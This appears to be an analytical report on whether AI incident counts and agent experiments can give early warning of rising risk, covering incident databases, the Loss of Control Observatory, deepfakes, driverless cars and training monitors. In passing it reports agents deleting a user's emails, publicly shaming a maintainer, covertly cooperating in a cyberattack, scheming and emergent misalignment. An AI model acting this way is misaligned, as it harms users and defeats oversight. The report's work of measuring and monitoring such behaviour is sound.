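The AI Incident Database collects events from news stories and public submissions. In October 2025, it held about 1,200 incidents, backed by 5,300 separate reports. Atherton (2025) lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025. Later roundups give totals of 108, 109 and 148 for the following quarters, assuming that the entry numbers run without gaps. Chance would typically move a count of this size by about 10 either way, so the last rise is probably not just chance. However, it may not mean that more incidents happened that quarter, because entries are counted by when an editor added them, which may be long after the event.

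Reporting delays vary by subject. For driverless cars, the average gap between an incident and a report of it was 170 days. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies that half of the reports came within about 17 days, but a tenth took more than 15 months. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day and the average was 17 days.

Analysts can correct recent monthly counts for reports that have not yet arrived, but the correction can create a false warning. In the deepfake series, Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month's count by up to five. Suppose a month will eventually have ten incidents on average, and a fifth of them have been reported so far. The count then averages 2, with a variance of 2. Multiplying it by five restores the average of 10 but raises the variance to 50, five times the variance of a complete count. The correction therefore increases variance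 at the end of the record, where a monitor looks for a warning.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on a database of news articles and lists about 17,600 AI incidents and hazards. It counts broadly enough to include Barclays reducing its workforce by 5% as it used more AI. The monitor also counts news events rather than individual harms, so OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single incident covering more than 300 cases from the Loss of Control Observatory. According to the monitor's page, incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news. Measuring incidents as a share of AI news removes some of the effect of media interest, but the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI investment.

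The Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gathers screenshots and shared chats that users post on X. Developers can see far more. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. The Observatory had found fewer than 1,700 by August, although some of the developers' episodes may come from tests rather than ordinary use. Developers also publish reports on the misuse of their models, but these mostly describe selected cases, so outsiders can't calculate a rate of misuse from them.

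Mandatory reports would be the best public source. California already requires them for driverless cars being tested. More broadly, the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious AI incidents, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues described the EU duties as still to come and California's wider reporting laws as emerging. Each new duty will raise the count of reported incidents from a known date, so analysts will have to start a new series at that date.

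| Record | What it counts | Size | Typical delay | Amount of use known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Events in the news or submitted by the public | 148 entries, May–July 2026 | One day (recent deepfakes) to months (cars) | No |
| OECD monitor | News events labelled as incidents or hazards | About 17,600 in total | Follows the news | No |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Cases that users post on X | 306 in July 2026 | Four weeks for the July total | No |
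| California collision reports | Collisions of driverless cars on test | Up to 22 a month | Up to 10 days | Yes, miles driven |

### Driverless cars: news stories against mandatory reports

Companies that test driverless cars on California's roads must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the AI Incident Database with a nearly complete count of these collisions.

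The database contained 75 driverless car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and 73 of the 128 months had none. If incidents followed a Poisson process, happening independently at a constant rate of 0.59 a month, about 71 months would have none. In the monthly series that Abraham and colleagues modelled, the variance was 0.75 and the mean 0.62, so there was little clustering for an indicator to detect.

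An appendix to the same paper gives variances 12 to 14 times the mean, apparently because that analysis counted news reports instead of incidents. Each car incident had 7.5 reports on average. If the number of reports per incident followed a geometric distribution, in which most incidents get a few reports and some get dozens, the variance would be 14 times the mean even if the incidents were independent. The apparent clustering would come entirely from multiple reports of the same incident.

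The monthly counts in the database barely followed the mandatory reports. Their correlation was 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised it to no more than 0.199, which was not significant. The correlation is low partly because news coverage is biased and partly because so few collisions reach the database. If companies reported an average of 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and each collision had an independent 6% chance of reaching the database, the database would be an unbiased sample, but the correlation would still be only about 0.37.

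Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of the count. The two records agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database because more than half of its months had no incidents. Those months fell into a phase that the mandatory record never entered, which capped agreement at 46%.

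The paper gives the overlap between the records as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months. An appendix numbers October 2023 as month 57, which fits a count starting at zero in January 2019. On that numbering, 85 months would run to January 2026, 11 months after the incident data end. If the comparison included those 11 months as empty, the agreement between the records would look worse than it was.

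The most instructive mismatch between reports and collisions followed the robotaxi company Cruise's suspension of operations in October 2023, after one of its cars had reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the database's count rose slightly over the next six months because of the press coverage. A monitor that relied on news would have shown a small increase in risk after the cars had stopped operating.

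Mileage data covered four years, in which the database recorded 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million miles. The number of incidents was flat, while the rate per mile fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incident count is explained by more driving rather than more danger. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Their trend line implies that the rate roughly halved, but with so few incidents, even a change that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The incidents also came from several states, while the mileage covered only California.

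Given these results, Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts read the individual reports and judge the phase themselves. From their own reading, they picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. They did so in hindsight, and acknowledge that all three are changes in deployment rather than in the safety of the cars. A list of such dates may still be more useful for monitoring than another indicator, because it helps to rule out false alarms.

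### Deepfakes and the break of March 2022

Deepfakes have no equivalent of the mandatory collision reports. The database gained 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. They averaged about 0.2 a month until mid-2020 and 13.2 a month from February 2025.

Abraham and colleagues tried to separate growing risk from growing use and attention. As a proxy for exposure, they added up the stars users had given to eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. They then fitted a model that predicts each month's incidents from this exposure index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth curve over time. They defined excess risk as the difference between the observed and predicted counts on a logarithmic scale, and used changepoint detection to divide it into periods with different averages.

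In their main analysis, Abraham and colleagues placed a break in March 2022. The excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean over the next 43 months, and they describe the shift as irreversible.

There was clearly a large rise, but its date and shape are uncertain. A finer division of the same series puts the main jump in January 2023 and the last eight months back near the average, even though those months had the most incidents. A robustness check with the same half-life and changepoint setting as the main analysis put the break in September 2021.

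The program also seems to have tested only every fifth month as a possible break, which some software does by default. In the finer division, every period before the last lasts a multiple of five months (40, 15, 15 and 25). The breaks in the paper's main comparison of car records also fall at multiples of five months from January 2019. Two of the three breaks in the database's car series matched breaks in the mandatory reports, but with so few possible dates, this would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

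Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But in their list of tools, they say Roop triggered a "viral explosion" in 2023, so it can hardly explain a break in March 2022. It would better fit the rise in raw counts in 2023.

The method used to adjust the counts causes further problems. The model's smooth curve already allows for accelerating growth, so the excess risk measures departures from that acceleration, not the level of harm. In the early years, about four months in five had no incidents. Zero has no logarithm, so the excess risk in those months depends on the small number used in its place. Abraham and colleagues also rejected a noise setting that fitted the counts better because it left "residuals too smooth for downstream changepoint detection". They report that other noise settings gave the same two-level pattern, which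 is reassuring about that choice but not about the curve or the replacement for zero.

Their policy results are based on very little data. They credit a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a significant reduction in risk by comparing the three months before it with the three months after. The database was then gaining about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so each period would have contained about one incident.

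The effect of media attention on incident counts is just as hard to remove. A rise of one standard deviation in Google searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a 15% fall to a fourfold rise. A real wave of deepfakes may also increase searches, and adjusting for searches would then remove part of the change the analyst wants to find.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that their method detects the shift a year before it shows in the raw counts, although they needed data up to September 2025 to place the break in March 2022. Between October 2021 and December 2022, the database gained roughly ten deepfake incidents, compared with four or five at the earlier rate. Someone watching at the time might have become curious, but could not have known that the rise would last. Even with the full record, three forecasting methods gave 2.6, 8.8 and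 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

Nor does a plateau of 43 months show that the shift is irreversible, because the tools stayed available throughout.

### The Observatory's rise, fall and rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the Observatory's first dataset by filtering posts on X. From 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, their searches returned 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded 95% of these. A second model scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Many of these covered the same events, and 112 were about an agent that deleted a user's emails. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

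Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. A cutoff of 6 would have left only 182 incidents, so a slightly stricter or more lenient model could greatly change the total. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored the whole dataset with one model, which keeps their five months comparable.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI by 1.3. This is good evidence that more talk about AI doesn't fully explain the increase. But as Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge, people may also have used agents more, or become more likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong. At least nine new models and agent tools came out during these months. If people ran five times as many agent sessions, the number of incidents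 per session would not have changed.

Later figures show that reading this as a shift to a new level would have been risky. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August update, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. The series rose from 2.0 incidents per day in the first month to a peak of 10.5 in March, fell to 5.3 in June and reached 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had estimated growth of 47% a month. Four more months at that rate would have brought the monthly count to about 1,500 by early July, around five times the actual number.

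The rise in July may reflect more reporting by users. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an attack that month by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress demanded urgent action in response. Users who had read about the attack may have watched their own agents more closely, or been more likely to post about misbehaviour. The published totals can't separate this from a real change in the agents.

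The early months may also be incomplete. The dataset starts in October 2025, but The News International reports in *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) that monitoring began in November, and Sina says the Observatory was founded in February 2026. If the researchers collected the first posts retrospectively, they would have missed any that users had already deleted, which would exaggerate the growth.

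The rise from June to July also shows how the classic indicators can mislead. If monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, an increase from 158 to 306 nearly doubles their variance without any loss of stability. After allowing for the trend, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found about 1.8 times the variance a Poisson process would give, but that factor applies to both months and leaves the ratio between their variances unchanged.

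Autocorrelation would rise as well. Suppose daily incidents were independent, averaging 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July. An analyst who did not remove the trend would find a variance of 5.3 and no autocorrelation in June, but a variance of 12.9 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.4 over the two months. A single change in level, which a news story could have caused, would have produced both classic signs.

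### Could these series carry a warning?

Early warning signals apply only to systems that can tip, and driverless cars are a poor candidate. One collision doesn't cause others, and the number of incidents depends mostly on how many cars the companies put on the road. Deepfake fraud is a more plausible candidate because fraudsters can copy each other. Abraham and colleagues considered self-exciting models, which could have measured this copying, but the data were too sparse to fit them.

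The best-documented feedback is in news reporting. Four days after Atherton called deepfake fraud a default business model in a roundup, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues mention this to show how much authority an informal blog post can gain. Because the database collects news stories, such headlines could also raise its count, so a shift in these records might reflect only a change in public attention.

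Even if fraud were recovering more slowly from disturbances, this would probably be hard to see in the counts. Suppose the underlying rate of deepfake incidents averages 6.5 a month, as it did after March 2022, with a standard deviation of 20% of that average and an autocorrelation of 0.3. If recovery slows until the autocorrelation is 0.8, the variance of the underlying rate grows two and a half times. But because most of the variation in such small counts is chance, the variance of the recorded counts would rise only from 8.2 to 10.8, and their autocorrelation from 0.06 to 0.32. With 43 months of data before the change and 43 after it, each rise would be about one standard error.

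Counting noise would hardly matter in a platform's own logs. With 10,000 cases a month, chance would move the count by about 1%, compared with real fluctuations of 20%. The logs would also record the number of sessions, the missing measure of exposure.

Even large counts can mislead when misusers adapt. Victims can report a deepfake only if they recognise it. As fakes improve, more of them may go unnoticed, and reports could fall while fraud grows. A platform's count of detected misuse could also fall while misuse grows, if offenders learn to avoid its classifier or move to a model they can run themselves.

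No one has tested whether the early warning indicators would show anything that the daily counts do not, but the Observatory's figures suggest they would probably add little. If daily counts followed a Poisson process, the June and July averages would differ by nearly seven standard errors, and the variances by only about one and a half. The monthly total therefore shows the change far more clearly than the variance does, although neither shows its cause.

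The AI Incident Database could in principle supply the comparison series for a proper test. Abraham and colleagues used a language model to sort every incident into the categories of a standard list of AI risks, so a researcher could calculate the same indicators for each category. The small number of incidents is again the obstacle. Deepfakes alone make up about a quarter of the database, so most other categories would be even sparser than the series in which the indicators were too weak to detect.

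Sparse records are better suited to questions that a single case can answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels based on where a worrying behaviour has occurred. At level 1 the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Such a scheme needs only a few verified cases, not a rate, a measure of exposure or a long history. The Observatory already provides candidate cases, such as the agent that publicly shamed a software maintainer after he rejected its code.

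## Shifts in the behaviour of AI agents

Public incident records reflect changes in how agents are used and how incidents are reported, as well as changes in the agents themselves. Researchers who run agents themselves largely avoid this problem, because they control the conditions, log every action and can repeat the experiment. Their studies cover groups of agents, single agents on long tasks, models in training and the text of a single answer. Behaviour changes differently in each of these settings, so a warning signal that works in one may be useless in another.

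### A community that can collapse

*Human Values Matter* is the most explicit attempt so far to find a tipping point in a group of agents. In the main experiments, 25 GPT-4o agents share three factories. Each agent starts with about eight units of resources and needs about one a day. It can work, explore, do nothing, spend resources to create another agent, give resources away, attack a neighbour or propose merging two factories. An agent that runs out of resources drops out. The researchers changed the agents' values through short prompts, for example by suppressing benevolence, which here means concern for the people one deals with often.

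To look for stable states, the researchers started communities with between 3 and 33 agents, gave the prompt to half of the agents and calculated how much the population changed per day, on average, at each size. The average change was zero at two sizes. The larger was a stable equilibrium, to which populations tended to return. The smaller was unstable, like the hilltop in the landscape picture, and populations below it tended to die out. The difference between the two sizes is roughly the number of agents a community can lose before it collapses.

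| Condition | Distance between the two levels | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.0 agents | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 agents | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Without power-seeking values | 11.2 agents | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Without tradition | 21.4 agents | 0.958 | 23 days |

The autocorrelations come from a separate test of critical slowing down, and they fall in the order the theory predicts. Autocorrelation was 0.985 in the unmodified community and 0.958 in the community furthest from collapse.

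The last column gives the recovery time calculated from each autocorrelation with the formula e^(−kD). Most of these times are longer than a typical run, since the project's simulations lasted 46 days on average and were set to run for at most 100. The autocorrelations therefore probably reflect something besides recovery from small disturbances. A community that starts with 3 or 33 agents may take weeks to approach its equilibrium, and its population stays below or above average throughout. This slow approach alone produces a high autocorrelation unless the analyst removes the trend, and the researchers measured deviations from an average instead. They also used only runs that did not collapse.

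Even if the autocorrelations are right, they are a comparison between communities under different conditions. The agents' values stayed fixed during each run, so no control parameter was drifting towards a threshold, and the test did not forecast the collapse of any particular community. A test of forecasting would need runs in which the share of agents without benevolence rises slowly, alongside runs in which it stays the same.

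The researchers varied this share between runs in steps of 25 percentage points. When they removed benevolence, outcomes changed abruptly at around 25%. But with only five settings, a steep but smooth change would look much like a threshold.

The feedback behind the collapse is also unclear. According to the paper, a factory becomes productive only once enough agents gather there. But with the published settings, each additional worker lowers output per worker: one worker produces 18% of a factory's capacity, six produce about 8% each and 20 about 5% each. A group that loses members therefore has more output per survivor. The collapses must have another cause, perhaps attacks or a failure to merge factories. Until someone identifies it, it is hard to say which other groups of agents would have a similar threshold.

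### Calculating a threshold from single agents

Researchers can put the same question to one agent thousands of times, which may make a generic warning signal unnecessary. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used repeated questioning to predict how political posts spread among 1,000 agents. Each simulation starts with a few randomly chosen agents sharing a post. Each remaining agent learns how many of the accounts it follows have shared the post and decides whether to share it too. It decides again whenever that number rises, and the cascade ends when a round brings no new sharers.

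Before predicting the cascades, Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that a single agent shares when m of the k accounts it follows have done so. They asked 200 times for each combination. Because an agent gets a new chance each time another contact shares, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) · (1 − f(2, k)) · … · (1 − f(m, k)).

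If f is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for one, two and three sharing contacts, the probability that the agent has shared the post by the time three contacts have is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 57%. Given F, an existing theory of cascades predicts how far the post will spread from any number of initial sharers.

The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points. On the denser of two random networks, a post reached at least half of the agents if enough of them shared it at the start. This threshold ranged from 6% to 21% of agents, depending on the post.

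The method fails if it ignores how many contacts an agent has. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When it saw 20 of 100 contacts share the post, the same proportion, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over the number of contacts, the theory predicted that a tiny group could set off a large cascade in networks with a few very well-connected agents. In the full simulations, this took between 6% and 15% of the agents, depending on the post.

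An operator with measurements like these can locate the threshold before anything spreads and compare it with the number of agents already sharing. Slower recovery would be of little use as a warning here, because the initial sharers all appear at once and a signal has no time to build up. The theory does include an effect related to critical slowing down. If each extra share leads to G further shares, the total effect is 1/(1 − G), the same formula as for the branching ratio, and this total grows without limit at the tipping point. Small errors in the measured responses are amplified in the same way, so predictions are least reliable close to the threshold.

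The match is close partly because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so f describes them completely. The study also used one small model, one prompt and four posts, and needed about two million queries per post. Agents that remember past interactions or follow different instructions would need many more measurements. An operator could still extend the approach to misconduct by measuring how often an agent breaks a rule after seeing m of k other agents break it, then calculating whether the rule-breaking would spread.

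Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in 2025 that a committed minority can also tip a population of agents from one shared convention to another.

### Single agents on long tasks

Many agents keep notes from earlier tasks and consult them later. Performance can decline as the notes accumulate, possibly because they become so similar that the agent retrieves the wrong ones. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) tested whether growing similarity, or any of 13 other statistics of the notes, gives advance warning of this decline. They chose the statistics and the criteria for success before looking at the agents' accuracy, which most studies of early warning signals do not do.

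Gupta and colleagues analysed 805 saved sets of notes from 13 memory systems, using changepoint detection to find when accuracy first turned down and when each statistic first changed. The main statistic, the average similarity between notes, had a median lead of zero across the seven series in which both changes were detectable. The most promising statistic, the distance from each note to its nearest neighbour, changed a median of 50 tasks before accuracy did, but its p-value rose from 0.005 to 0.105 after correction for the number of tests. At most 18 series were usable for any statistic, so a modest real effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

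In a second analysis, Gupta and colleagues looked for changes before the first test after peak accuracy. Nearest-neighbour distance now had a clearly significant lead of 50 tasks, but the number of notes had the same lead, so the more elaborate measure gave no earlier warning.

They also trained classifiers on these records and applied them to new runs of up to 5,000 tasks. In runs with a capped memory size, which did not collapse, 57% of the classifiers' decisions were false alarms. One memory design did collapse, and the classifiers detected only 18% of its failures, even though the agent was by then solving no tasks.

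That collapse happened because the agent inserted all of its notes into every prompt, and between tasks 2,000 and 2,250 the notes outgrew the 272,000 tokens (word fragments) that the model accepts. The notes had grown by an average of 129 tokens per task up to task 2,000 and by 128 per task after that. From the early growth rate, an observer could have predicted well over a thousand tasks ahead that the agent would fail at around task 2,100. This is a small example of Perrier's advice to find the control parameter and measure it directly, though the agent's score could not fall far, since it had only been solving two to four of the 50 test tasks.

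*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) proposes another control parameter, the amount of changing information an agent must track. In three simulated environments, agents worked reliably up to a critical load and failed sharply beyond it.

A sharp drop in performance does not require two stable states. If a heavier load lowers an agent's reliability from 99.9% to 99% per step, its chance of completing 300 steps without an error falls from 74% to 5%. The agent would perform well again as soon as it got a lighter task, so there would be no hysteresis. Knowing the critical load would still help an operator keep tasks well below it.

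### Failures during training

A training run produces a dense record, and the developer sets its control parameters. Runs still fail, sometimes after using a lot of computing power. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well monitors can anticipate these failures. They matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy ones. In some of the failed runs, the reward had collapsed or the loss (the training error) had jumped and never recovered. In others, the model had moved too far from its starting point, or the numbers had become invalid.

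Each monitor used a stretch of the log that covered 10% of the planned training and ended 2%, 5% or 10% before the failure. For healthy runs, it used the same stretch. The table gives the AUCs.

| Monitor | 2% before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Decision trees using curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
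| Curve extrapolation (LC-PFN) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

There was some warning, but it was weak and faded quickly. The language models, which read the whole log and a description of the run, did about as well as decision trees that used only statistics of the curve. Extrapolating the curve was no better than guessing, which suggests that the failures usually did not continue a visible trend. The warning also depended on the type of failure. When the model moved too far from its starting point, the trees had an AUC of 0.58 at 10% before failure and did worse than guessing at 15%.

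Zhao and colleagues then ran the monitors as a developer would, with a fixed threshold that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The decision trees caught 41% of the failures and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%. A rule that reacted to unusual spikes in the loss caught 17%, about as many as random alarms would catch. A rule based on the model's distance from its starting point caught 51%, but Zhao and colleagues had also used that distance to label 38 of the 100 failures.

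If one run in ten fails, the decision trees would correctly flag 41 of every 1,000 runs and wrongly flag about 185. Stopping every flagged run would therefore mostly stop healthy ones, so it would be more sensible to examine the flagged runs more closely.

A training run can also succeed by every technical measure and still make a model's behaviour worse. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

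*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment on 36 runs. The monitor detects misalignment well but gives almost no advance warning. It raises an alarm when its estimate of misalignment reaches 6%. In 24 runs, the monitor raised an alarm and misalignment actually crossed this level. The alarm came before the crossing in four of these runs, at the crossing in 16 and after it in four, with an average lead of 0.4 training steps. All five false positives were followed, sooner or later, by a real crossing in the same run, so the monitor rarely raises an alarm in a run without a crossing.

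Early warning matters less in training than in a lake, because a developer can return to a saved version of the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined fine-tuning runs of 40 steps, with the model saved every five steps. On average, 93% of the learning of the intended task came before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven combinations of model and random seed that became misaligned, stopping at an earlier saved version avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

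Frequent tests and saved versions can provide much of the benefit expected of an early warning signal. They also suit the data better, since eight measurements per run are far too few for a moving window. However, developers have to test for the right behaviour, because they will not know to return to an earlier version if nobody measures the change.

### Warnings within a single answer

Some failures begin at a particular word, as when a model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses such loops to show that AUC can be a misleading measure of early warning. The usual test scores each finished answer by the highest alarm level anywhere in it, so a monitor that reacts long after the loop has started can score as well as one that reacts before the loop starts.

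De Negri and colleagues included a deliberately useless monitor that flags an answer only when it reaches the length limit. Its AUC was about 0.999 on all three models they studied, although it can never give advance warning.

They compared this rule with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes. They set each probe's threshold so that about 5% of healthy answers would trigger an alarm, then measured when the first alarm came relative to the start of the loop. The table gives the results for probes that leave the model unchanged. A random monitor also raises some alarms early by chance, so its share of early alarms is the baseline.

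| Model | AUC | Alarms before the loop | Random alarms before the loop | Median timing of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The AUCs are nearly identical, but the probes usually warn in time on Apertus and Llama and too late on Mistral. Their advantage also shrank on unfamiliar kinds of question, where only 20% of the alarms on Llama came before the loop.

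Loops are rare, which limits the value of even the best probe in the table. The main test for Apertus contained about 3,650 answers, of which 116 had a loop. The probe would have given advance warning of about 76 of these loops and false alarms for about 200 answers without a loop, so only about a quarter of all its alarms would have been useful. A developer might still accept this many false alarms, because regenerating part of an answer takes little compute.

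The closest counterpart to rising autocorrelation is the share of recent tokens that repeat earlier ones. On Apertus, rules based on this share raised 27–30% of their first alarms before the loop, hardly more than random alarms did. This is expected, because repetition appears in the text only after the first cycle of the loop is complete. The probes picked up information that was not yet in the text, but part of it may have been the length of the answer, since loops on Apertus and Llama typically began after healthy answers had ended.

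### New versions of a model

After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer replaces it, and its behaviour then changes in a single step. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that the rate of out-of-bounds behaviour in one Anthropic test was 39% for Claude Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. Monitoring fluctuations in the older model's behaviour could not have predicted this drop, because it came from training a new version. A later version could make behaviour worse just as suddenly.

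The thresholds can also change with a new model. The critical load in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* depends on the model, and *Human Values Matter* cautions that its collapse thresholds do too. The probes for repetition loops had to be trained separately for each model and still worked much worse on one of them. An operator therefore can't assume that a setting that was safe for the old version is safe for the new one, or that its normal range of fluctuations will be the same.

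Between releases, the slow changes are in how people use a model, such as the tasks and permissions they give it. The operator can measure these changes directly. Before switching to a new version, the operator can also test the model at settings well beyond current use to see where its behaviour starts to deteriorate.

### Timing the recovery of copies

Variance and autocorrelation are indirect measures of how quickly a system recovers from a disturbance. Ecologists rely on them because they can rarely disturb a whole lake, let alone several identical ones. An operator can measure an AI agent's recovery directly by saving its state, making copies, disturbing some of them and timing how long they take to return to normal.

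An agent can recover from a disturbance only if it has an equilibrium to return to. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports evidence of such an equilibrium in long conversations. A model's answers gradually diverged from those of a reference model, but the divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing with every turn. The paper describes this with an equation that includes a pull back towards equilibrium. If that pull removed a fifth of any deviation per turn, the deviation would halve in about three turns.

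Researchers have already disturbed agents for other purposes. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines a "recovery profile", for which a tester misleads an agent, sends it corrective prompts and measures how far it has returned to its original behaviour. If the agent's distance from that behaviour falls from 0.4 to 0.1, it has recovered by 75%. Because the prompts help the agent recover, the score measures how well it responds to correction, and an agent that never recovers by itself could still score highly.

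Two experiments tested how groups of language-model agents respond to disruption. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that human groups coped better than groups of agents, whose recovery depended heavily on being able to exchange messages. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), agents converged on a narrow range of ideas as they talked. Researchers repeatedly inserted unrelated text over 200 rounds, but the groups moved away from those ideas only temporarily.

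Quick recovery is therefore not always desirable, since a group may return to a harmful state. The inserted text also appeared only in the agents' prompts and not directly in their stored memories, so much of the disturbance ended as soon as the text was gone. A test that made a lasting change would be more informative.

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a company's agent becomes less stable as its document collection grows. The operator saves the agent partway through a task, makes pairs of copies, and plants a misleading note in the memory of one copy in each pair. Both copies then continue in an isolated environment without correction, while the operator measures how much their behaviour differs. In the simple model of recovery, the average difference shrinks over time t as e^(−kt), so the operator can estimate the recovery rate k from these measurements.

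If the note moves the agent by three times its usual fluctuation, about 140 pairs of copies would be enough to estimate k to within roughly 10%, with each copy running for one recovery time. A single undisturbed record would need to cover 200 recovery times for the same precision. The copies use somewhat more computing in total, but they can run simultaneously, so the estimate is ready before conditions have changed much. The usual indicators are limited because they need long windows, during which conditions can change.

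Repeating the test with more documents would show whether recovery is slowing. Estimating where the threshold lies is harder, because the estimate depends on the type of threshold. According to *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), the recovery rate shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance before a fold, but in direct proportion to it before a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation. Suppose the recovery rate k is 0.89 with 20 documents, 0.77 with 40 and 0.63 with 60. If the threshold is a fold, it lies at about 100 documents. If it is a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation, a straight line through the last two values puts it at about 150. Another test at 80 documents would hardly distinguish the two cases, because the predicted values of k are 0.45 and 0.49.

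More simply, the operator can give some copies of the agent 120 documents and see whether they fail. An isolated copy is expendable, whereas nobody can push a real lake over its threshold just to find out where it is. Where this test is possible, it is more direct than any early warning signal.

Stability also includes *resistance*, the largest disturbance a system can absorb without tipping. *Memory reshapes stability landscapes* (2026) distinguishes resistance from recovery speed and describes a trade-off between the two. In one simulated case, memory of past states made recovery about 50 times slower. An agent with a long memory might similarly recover slowly without being close to a threshold. To check, the operator could plant more and more misleading notes until some copies fail to recover. If the number of notes needed falls as the collection grows, the agent is becoming easier to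 tip, whatever its recovery speed.

Copying an agent works best when its surroundings can be copied too. Users who change how they treat the agent, and agents run by other companies, are much harder to reproduce. If the feedback that causes a shift involves these users or agents, isolated copies may recover perfectly even when the deployed system is close to tipping.

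## Other ways to detect a shift, and how to test a warning

For misuse such as a fraud network, a monitor has only counts, because nobody can save a copy of the network and disturb it to see how quickly it recovers. Some older methods for count data do not assume a tipping point. They respond to a rise whatever its cause, so any claim that variance or autocorrelation gives early warning has to be judged against them.

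### The cumulative-sum alarm

Factories and health agencies have long used the *cumulative sum* to detect a lasting rise in faults or infections. Each week, the monitor subtracts a reference value from the new count and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero so that quiet weeks don't hide a later rise. The total in week t is S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), where x_t is the week's count and k is the reference value. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h.

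Suppose a platform normally gets 10 reports of a certain fraud a week and wants to know if the level has risen to 15. For Poisson counts, the best reference value is (15 − 10)/ln(15/10), or 12.33, the count that is equally likely at either level. Steady counts of 15 add 2.67 a week to the running total, so with a limit of 10 the alarm goes off in week four, when the total reaches 10.67. At a total of 10, the counts since the last reset are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely at a level of 15 as at a level of 10.

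Real counts vary randomly, so the delay varies too, but it averages just over four weeks. False alarms occur about once every six years. A simpler rule that raises an alarm in any week with 20 or more reports has nearly the same false-alarm rate but takes eight weeks on average to detect the same shift.

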